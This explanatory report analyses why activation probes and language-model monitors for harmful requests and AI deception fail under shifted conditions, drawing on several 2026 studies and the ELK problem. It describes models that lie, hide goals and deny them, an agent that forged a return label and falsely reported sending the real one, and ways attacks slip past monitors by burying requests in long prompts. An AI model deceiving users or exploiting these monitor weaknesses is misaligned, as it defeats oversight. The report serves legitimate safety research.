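The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for software. Article 13 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must supply instructions that state the level of accuracy they tested for, the metrics they used, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people and what input data it needs. Article 13 does not require equal accuracy in every circumstance. Article 15 separately requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves room for a system to fail under some conditions.

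These instructions would resemble an instrument's rated operating conditions, but with weaker guarantees. A scale's specification gives a temperature range and a maximum error within it. Article 13 sets no maximum error, and a provider could satisfy parts of it with a description such as "accuracy may fall in poor lighting". The user would learn that poor lighting can cause more mistakes, but not how dim the light has to be or how many more to expect.

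The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. If a company then sells an AI-based oximeter tested only on people with light skin, it will have no figures to report for anyone else, though after two decades of published studies it could hardly argue that the difference was unforeseeable.

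## How a probe comes to fail on part of its inputs

Developers calibrate a probe on texts they have labelled in advance, and it can work well on similar texts but badly on others, just as a pulse oximeter can misread patients unlike the volunteers it was calibrated on. A probe's calculation is simple enough to write on one line, so researchers can often find out why it fails.

### From activations to a verdict

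A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations for every token, and the list is often thousands of numbers long. To build a probe for harmful requests, a developer picks a layer, often near the middle, and collects its activations for many prompts labelled harmful or harmless.

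A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list. It scores a token by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products, which mathematicians write as w·x. If there were only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights 2 and −1, the token would score 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The simplest way to score a whole prompt of n tokens is to take the average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

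Kramár and colleagues add a constant to this score and convert the result to a number p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. The developer then chooses a threshold on a separate set of labelled prompts. The weights and threshold are then fixed, and the probe flags any new prompt that scores above the threshold.

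We can picture each token's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe's weights define a direction in that space, and its score measures how far along that direction a point lies. Training looks for a direction that separates the two groups of examples, but many directions may separate them, and those directions can classify other texts differently.

A probe that passes its tests can fail on new inputs for several reasons. It may have learned a feature that merely accompanied the target in the training data, such as a theatrical tone in examples of lying. The model may represent the same information along a different direction in another context, so that the probe would need new weights to detect it. Or the scores may all rise or fall together, so that the original threshold gives different error rates.

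A researcher can train a new probe on the inputs where the old one fails. If the new probe succeeds, the activations still contain the information. To find out what the old probe was detecting, she needs examples in which only one of the target and the suspected substitute is present. If the old scores still rank the cases correctly, she may only need to move the threshold.

### Averaging over a million tokens

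Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests failed mainly because of how they combined the tokens' scores. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, but chose the thresholds using only short prompts. The short attacks in their tests had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request before a series of whole code repositories, after it, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

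Suppose that each token of an attack scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −2, and the threshold is 0. A 200-token attack on its own averages 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same attack raises the average only from −2 to −1.998. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the averages of harmless prompts are likely to differ by much more than 0.002.

The researchers also tested a linear probe that they trained in the same way, but they scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average rather than by the average over all its tokens. Each new token's score counts for half of the moving average, and the previous average counts for the other half. In the example above, four attack tokens in a row would raise the moving average from −2 to about 4.6, however long the prompt was.

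| | Average of all tokens | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32% | 5.41% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.95% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% |
| False alarms on harmless security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% |

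The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks, so the tokens of the attack still scored highly. The other probe missed these attacks because it averaged those high scores with the low scores of the surrounding text. The same may be true of many jailbreaks, since some of them work by adding text to a request.

The false alarms show how scores can shift with prompt length. A maximum taken over more tokens is more likely to be high by chance. If each harmless token had a one-in-ten-million chance of pushing the moving average over the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.01% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 8.6% of the time. A threshold chosen on short prompts is then too low for long ones. A developer could set a higher threshold for long prompts, but the published error rates don't show how many attacks the probe would then miss.

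### Instructions to deceive and the look of deception

It is harder to tell what a deception probe has learned, partly because lies and instructions to lie usually occur together in its training data. To get examples of lying, researchers usually write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, that tells the model to lie.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give false answers. Using the last token of each answer, the probes separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a formal academic.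 For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, no better than guessing.

Kumar argues that the probe had learned differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that these disappeared because the largest model followed the new style instructions so faithfully. Narrow training data probably contributed, but the choice of layer seems to have mattered more. The failing probe used layer 27 of the model's 62. In a later experiment, a probe trained on the same kind of plain examples but using layer 34 had an average AUROC of about 0.92 over the eight styles. On robotic answers, it scored 0.998, compared with 0.429 for the failing probe. The model therefore still represented the difference between honest and deceptive answers when it changed its style.

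However, that difference may have come from the instruction to deceive rather than from lying. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored that instruction and answered correctly. A lie detector should have treated these like honest answers. Instead, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe distinguished them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for actual lies. Kumar points out that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be useful to a monitor, but the results fit a simple detector of instructions equally well.

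The same probe did much worse on another kind of deception, in which the model's answer contradicted what other evidence suggested it believed. Its AUROC there was 0.147, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Retraining it at the layer that worked best for the new examples did not generally solve such problems. Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception lie along different directions, especially in larger models.

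Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested for the opposite error, false alarms, by collecting honest answers that look deceptive. They used two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One probe's training data came from paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other's came from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. In the tests, the model gave sarcastic answers, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or rehearsed a lying character's line as an actor. Every alarm was false because no one in these situations was trying to mislead anyone.

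Both probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of the sarcastic answers, game answers, counterfactual answers and recited lines. The rate was below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a character's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other probe flagged only 4%.

These probes were not specifically detecting an intention to deceive, nor were they simply detecting falsehood, since an actor reciting a lie and a translator translating one both repeat something false. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because in the examples that Gupta and colleagues print, the paraphraser and the translator add honest comments about their work, which could lower the average score. The alien in one example correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of the alien's answers may have failed to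 set off alarms because they were true.

Because the tests used only honest answers, they measure a false-alarm rate but can't show whether real lies told sarcastically would have scored even higher. If so, a higher threshold could separate the lies from the honest answers, and the problem would be partly a shift in scores. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

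Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception, because people can mislead each other by saying only true things. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026), some of the three language models tested could also reliably mislead without saying anything false. A probe trained to distinguish true statements from false ones measures the wrong property in these cases.

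### A truth probe that ranks everything backwards

An experiment with a simple game shows how a probe can be right on almost every case of one kind and wrong on almost every case of another. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, in its system prompt. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Each question contains a new code that assigns a letter to each answer, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

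Jayabahu rewarded a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 for playing this way until it lied to every rival in the test. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, over three training runs. If one bit was 1 and another was 0, the probe nearly always gave the 0 a higher score. When Jayabahu trained another probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the truth in a form a linear probe could find, although a researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide it from the probe.

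The first probe could not distinguish the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two are always the same with an ally. A simplified formula makes this clear. Let t be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. The prescribed answer is then rt. Suppose the probe's score combines the truth and the prescribed answer with weights a and c:

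score = at + crt

This becomes (a + c)t with an ally and (a − c)t with a rival. From examples with allies, we can learn about the sum a + c, but not about a and c separately. If a = 3 and c = 1, the probe ranks the truth correctly in both situations. If a = 1 and c = 3, it does equally well with allies but ranks everything backwards with rivals.

For the same reason, the probe's two AUROCs on rivals must add up to 1. If it scores 0.006 as a detector of the truth, it scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The probe still had a signal, but it was tracking something other than the truth. It may have been tracking the model's actual answer rather than the prescribed one, since the two never differ in a model that makes no mistakes.

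Probes trained only on allies do not always fail like this. In the models where the last-layer probe ranked the truth backwards, similar probes at some earlier layers were perfect. Jayabahu trained two other models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their last-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals, even though the ally examples were just as ambiguous. So the ambiguity allows a probe to fail on rivals, but whether it does depends on the model and the layer.

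The useful direction changes in another version of the game, where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two numbers instead of reading it in the prompt. Jayabahu applied probes that had learned the truth from allies and rivals in the original game to this version without retraining them. On one model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes trained on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was available, but along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

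Training a new probe for each context and comparing the results can be misleading, though. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B under 14 variants of its instructions and trained a new probe on conversations with allies under each. With rivals, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the way the model represented the truth. But most of this apparent change came from retraining the probe. A single probe, trained on allies under one further set of instructions and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants. Under one variant, the fixed probe and the new one were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080.

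The evidence that the truth "was never gone" has limits too. The original prompt states the bit, so the successful probes might be finding a stored copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. The probes trained on both allies and rivals also had about twice as many training examples as those trained on allies alone, and they needed correct labels for conversations in which the model lied. Jayabahu had those labels because he chose the secret bit, but a developer who suspects a model of lying about something she cannot check does not have them.

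### Two reporters that agree wherever anyone can check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating complicated machinery. To choose what to do, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which predicted video looks best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. To predict that video, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, but the people watching would see only a safe diamond.

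"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers can train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in the hard ones. We rely on the same hope when we train a probe on statements we can check and then use it on statements we can't.

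*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
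|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No diamond | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters get them right. A perfect test score on cases like these therefore doesn't show which reporter we have, and adding more of them wouldn't help, because the reporters would agree about those too. If the fake video entered the training data unnoticed, the person labelling it would write "yes", and training would then favour the human simulator.

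The two reporters are not necessarily equally likely. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that training would produce the honest reporter, because the predictor already has to work out what is happening, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But this depends on which reporter is easier to learn, and imitating how a person interprets a video might be simpler than translating the predictor's internal calculations.

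One suggestion from the Alignment Research Center's prize competition was to favor honest reporters over human simulators by rewarding answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same, while an honest reporter's answer also depends on what happened off camera. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A dishonest reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would vary as required without revealing what had happened.

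ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal as soon as someone described a plausible situation in which it would fail. By this standard, an evaluator must be reliable in every condition it could meet, however rare. A developer can't learn from these counterexamples how often training would produce a human simulator, and has to run experiments to find out whether a particular probe works. Some results are encouraging. Jayabahu cites work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that probes trained on truthful contexts usually track the model's knowledge rather than its output, if they use the model's middle layers. But researchers could establish this only because they knew the correct answers in the cases where the model's output was different.

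The vault's owners could also add independent cameras, much as the thermometer makers compared instruments of different kinds. Christiano and colleagues agree this is sensible, but they doubt it would be enough against a system that can find plans that fool all the cameras at once.

### Have the probes found beliefs?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that existing methods for reading a model's beliefs fail in practice and would probably not succeed even if language models have beliefs. One of the methods they tested, from Azaria and Mitchell, uses small neural networks instead of linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann trained these networks on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30b for true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. A probe for the last layer was right 82.6% of the time on scientific facts, which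 they had left out of the training data.

They then tested the probe on the negations of some of those facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Someone who believes a statement should disbelieve its negation, so a probe that measured belief should have reversed its output. Its accuracy was 40.8%, worse than guessing. If negating the statements had changed none of its outputs, its accuracy would have been about 17%, since every correct output would have become wrong and every wrong one correct. Negation seems to have changed some of the outputs, but far too few.

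Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes were still only 53% to 60% accurate on negated facts, depending on the layer. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training examples. In the formula for the secret bit, we can let r be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary statements again learns the sum a + c, but not a and c separately.

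Their broader objection is that training on more examples may only shift the probe's failures to other inputs. Developers could train on negations, but the probe might then fail on statements containing "or" and "if", or on subjects for which nobody has reliable labels. A feature such as "most people would accept this" could match the truth throughout the training data and differ from it in exactly the cases where we need help, as the human simulator does.

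One reply is that a general truth direction exists and the probes missed it because of their training data. Jayabahu reports that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) showed that a direction learned from ordinary statements mixes general truth with a component that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two. This answers the negation result fairly well, but not the broader objection, because the researchers had to know which feature was causing the confusion and needed labelled examples in which it differed from truth.

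Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, accept that earlier methods rested on flawed assumptions but propose a better probe instead of giving up on probing. Their probe can give more than two verdicts and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a verdict is. It therefore need not label every unfamiliar statement "true" or "false".

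Levinstein and Herrmann reject some well-known arguments that language models lack beliefs, and point out that a system may need to track the truth to do other things well. They think that whether a particular model does so is largely an empirical question. This suggests that finding the truth in a model's activations is not enough to show that it has a belief, because a belief should also influence what the model does. Jayabahu tested this influence by pushing the rewarded Gemma model's activations along the direction that had identified the secret bit perfectly. At the layers and strengths he tried, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. A stronger push on another model made more than half of the tested answers truthful, but it might simply have favoured one answer over the other.

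A developer may reasonably want a useful alarm without needing a theory of belief. A probe that detects instructions to deceive could be valuable if the danger is that someone will give a model such instructions, but it may be much less useful against a model that learned to lie in training. *Did you lie?* trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. When a prompt asked for lies, lie detectors did better on more capable models. When models had learned to lie in training, every detector that relied on activations or on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse.

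## How far better training and added checks widen the range

If a probe fails because its training examples were too similar, the obvious remedy is to add different ones. Kumar tried this on two sizes of Gemma 3. The new training set kept the plain honest and dishonest answers and added answers in pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic styles. Kumar then tested the probes on four styles that were not in the training set: Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic. The average AUROC on these was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

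The original probe for the larger model did no better than guessing, and most of the improvement came from changing the layer. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain answers ranked 7.9% of pairs in the wrong order, and training on the added styles as well reduced this to 1.7%. The gains were largest for sarcasm, which rose from 0.793 to 0.932, and Shakespearean, which rose from 0.902 to 0.999. The other two styles were already close to perfect.

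Training on four styles was enough to prepare the probe for other styles, though sarcasm still caused trouble. But the improved probe, like the original, may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Preparing a probe for other kinds of lie requires training it on examples of them.

### A much broader set of lies

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including answers given under pressure, deception games and assistants that misreport what their tools did. In half of them, the model's output includes a statement that earlier text in the transcript shows to be false. Anyone can check whether a transcript is labelled correctly by reading it, so the researchers didn't need to work out what each model believed.

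The researchers tested the probes on unfamiliar tasks in which an AI agent does routine computer work, sometimes with secret instructions to complete a side task as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". On two collections of tasks, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. Among language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, the best had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The probes were still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

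This is good evidence that broad training widens the range. The probes learned from short, mostly artificial conversations written by other models, yet they worked on long tasks the monitored model carried out itself. On the longer collection, however, they needed a more specific question, about "a hidden side task", because vaguer ones raised too many false alarms. A developer would have to suspect a hidden task before thinking to ask about one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

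They then tested lies that no reader could detect from the transcript, using eight versions of a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of them, and was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others and 0.63 on the last. Seven of the eight came from *Did you lie?*, where detectors had done badly on models that learned to lie in training. That failure now looks less general. But a much simpler method did about as well as the probe. It compares how likely the model is to admit the lie with how likely it is to deny it, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

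The eighth model shows that a probe's reliability can depend on who is asking. The model steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaves normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of its false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% of them when a free customer asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free customers may "believe" it has no such goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie and the probe is correct not to flag it. An auditor who asked as a free customer would still learn nothing about how the model treats businesses.

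### Training with few real examples

Models rarely deceive spontaneously, so a developer who wants to train on real misbehaviour may have only a handful of cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. They compared training sets with equally few negative examples to sets with many (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

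Using many negative examples raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty when there were one to ten positive examples, but hardly changed it when there were 50 to 150. Adding spam examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the language model's style.

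The extra negatives seem to improve a probe within its range more than they widen that range. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about three percentage points. This is not surprising, since training on ordinary emails helps a probe ignore them but gives it no examples of other spam. They also caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that success with it does not guarantee success with new and complex misbehaviour.

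### Finding a few tokens among a million

Training on varied examples does not cure a probe that averages an attack together with hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The MultiMax probe that Kramár and colleagues designed avoids the average. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a new list of numbers, yⱼ for token j. The probe has several sets of weights, v₁ to v_H, called heads. Each head scores every token, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

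score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(v_H·yⱼ)

Suppose one head gives three tokens the values 1, 4 and 0, and a second head gives them −1, 0 and 3. The score is the sum of each head's maximum, 4 + 3 = 7. Adding a million more tokens cannot lower it, because adding numbers to a list never lowers the list's maximum. For the same reason, a long harmless prompt has more chances than a short one to reach a high score by accident.

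Kramár and colleagues therefore also built a probe that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. The table compares both designs with the averaging probe and with an attention probe trained either on short prompts alone or on both short and long prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted average error |
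|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention, short training only | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long training added | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |

MultiMax caught almost every long attack but raised false alarms on about one in thirteen ordinary long prompts. A version with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless. The window probe missed a few more long attacks but raised far fewer false alarms.

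Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better than changing the design, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because activations for a million tokens do not fit easily into a chip's memory. For a company that retrains its probes with every new model, the window probe may be the better choice. Even with these improvements, every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of the attacks that were spread over several turns of conversation.

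### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A language model can judge unusual prompts better than most probes, but running one on all traffic is expensive. In a cascade, the developer sets two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts at or below the lower threshold go through, and prompts at or above the upper threshold raise an alarm. The language model reads only the prompts in between. Moving the thresholds farther apart sends it more prompts and raises the cost.

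Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted average error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the window probe. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and left the rest to the probe, the error fell below both figures. They report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These estimates are uncertain enough that the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash, but it is clearly cheaper.

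The lower threshold limits what a cascade can catch. Suppose 1,000 harmful prompts arrive, and the probe scores 40 of them below τ₁, 860 above τ₂ and 100 in between. The language model checks those 100 and misses 20, so the cascade misses 60 in total. With a perfect language model, the cascade would still miss the 40 that scored below τ₁, because they never reach that model.

A cascade helps in a failing range only if the probe's scores there are uncertain enough to trigger a further check. The averaging probe gives a short attack in a very long prompt almost the same score as harmless code, so most of these attacks would probably score below τ₁ and pass without one. Sorting prompts by length would avoid this, but only after someone has found the failing range.

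The language model also has to work in the conditions where the probe doesn't. Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, but the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41%, so a company that chose Flash Lite to save money would be sending its hardest cases to a monitor that fails on most of them.

### A high AUROC with many misses

Most of the favourable results for better training are AUROCs, which can be high even when a monitor misses many cases at any threshold a company would use. In one example, *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models everyday chores in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for instance with a corrupted file or a notice from someone in authority. One model could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own label, sent that and told the user it had sent the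 printable one.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine models, also judged whether the agents' reports, including its own, matched what the agents had done. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the records through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on records from Google's Gemini models, 37 with false claims and 295 without.

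| False alarms per harmless turn | Deceptive records caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

This can happen because the AUROC is also the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. A monitor that caught nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 2%, and everything after that, would have an AUROC of 0.98. If we treat the probe's three results in the table as points on one curve and join them with straight lines, the area under it is about 0.978, close to the published figure. Of that, 0.95 comes from false-alarm rates above 5%. On a service with a million harmless turns a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 50,000 false alarms, so few companies could use the part of the curve that contributes nearly all of the AUROC.

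A small difference in AUROC can hide a large advantage in the same way. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their best probe beat the best text monitor by only about 0.01 in AUROC. But on the largest Qwen model tested, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps the agent took after starting its hidden task than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, so a developer choosing a threshold in advance might not get exactly the same result.

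The *AgentDecept* percentages are rough, because with only 37 deceptive records, a measured hit rate of 56.8% is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 71%. The false-alarm column also counts turns, while the hit-rate column counts records. Agents took 16 turns on average, so the share of honest records with at least one false alarm could be higher than 2%. The probe was on GLM, which was reading Gemini's output, so it could detect signs of a false report in the text but had no access to Gemini's activations. A probe on the lying model itself might do better.

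### When a second monitor helps

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful requests and the developer adds another that also misses 10%, so that an alarm from either one counts. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss a request 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both fail in exactly the same range, they jointly miss 10%, and the second monitor has added only its false alarms. If their failing ranges don't overlap at all, they jointly miss nothing. In general, for miss rates m₁ and m₂,

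max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

Two monitors can miss the same cases even when neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are in very long documents, and each monitor misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest, which comes to 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of harmful requests, more than three times the 1% a developer would get by multiplying the two overall rates.

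Published miss rates are sometimes enough to rule out a combination. The attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.88% of long attacks, and Flash Lite missed 55.41%. These rates add up to about 143%, so at least 43% of the long attacks escaped both. Flash missed only 6.06%, so at most 6.06% could have escaped both the probe and Flash.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured joint misses among five monitors that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Four were language models, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules, each of which searches the text of the action for a dangerous pattern. A monitor should block 560 of the 1,119 test actions.

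| Pair of monitors | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an effective number of independent monitors, n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g), where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two language models, n is about 1.3, so the second added about as much as a third of an independent monitor. For the rules and a language model, n is about 2. Choosing language models from different companies made little difference. The rules were less accurate than either language model, but adding them to one helped much more than adding a second language model, presumably because searching for patterns and interpreting text fail on different actions.

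Making one monitor more accurate may not improve a combination of monitors. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the language models, the added rules caught nothing new. The language models already caught nearly all of the actions that the added rules caught, and the original combinations caught all of them. A developer who tested each monitor separately would have counted the added rules as an improvement.

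A monitor that fails in different places from another must still work reasonably well in the condition at hand. On a separate collection of actions, mostly from areas the original rules did not cover, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if their misses are independent of a language model's, the rules would still miss about half of what the model misses. The data show no clear link between the two sets of misses but are too few to rule one out, so Yang does not claim that the rules and the language models are independent in general.

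Research on other tasks suggests that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If monitors follow the same pattern, a pair of them may become less useful together as each one improves.

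Majority voting does not make evaluators reliable, because it can discard a correct answer that only a few models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A developer of monitors could instead act whenever any monitor raises an alarm. That would catch a harmful request that only one of 15 monitors recognised, but it would also mean acting on every false alarm. If each monitor raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the 15 together could raise them on up to 15%.

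Yang measured these joint miss rates on a fixed set of actions that nobody was changing in response to the monitors. Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do little to reduce the success of adversaries who adapt to the defence.

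## What happens when cases are selected for passing the evaluator

Even if an evaluator fails only in conditions that ordinary cases almost never meet, those failures can decide the outcome when someone compares many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose an employer gives applicants an online test and hires whoever scores highest. One applicant in a thousand has seen the answers and gets full marks regardless of ability. The test measures everyone else's ability perfectly, and none of them gets full marks.

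If the employer looks at one random applicant's score, it misleads her one time in a thousand. If she hires the best of n applicants, she gets a cheat whenever there is at least one among them. Let ε be the share of applicants who have seen the answers. The chance that a single applicant hasn't seen them is 1 − ε, and the chance that none of n independent applicants has is (1 − ε)^n. Therefore

P(the winner is in the failing range) = 1 − (1 − ε)^n

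The table uses ε = 0.001. It also gives the winner's average ability, in standard deviations above the average applicant, assuming that ability follows a bell curve and that cheats are no more or less able than anyone else.

| Applicants | Chance that the winner is a cheat | Winner's average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
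| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Choosing from more applicants helps at first, because the best of 100 honest people is usually better than the best of ten. The benefit peaks at about 130 applicants, and with 10,000 the employer does no better than hiring at random, even though her test is still accurate for 99.9% of the people who take it. She would not notice the decline from the scores, because the winning score only goes up as the pool grows.

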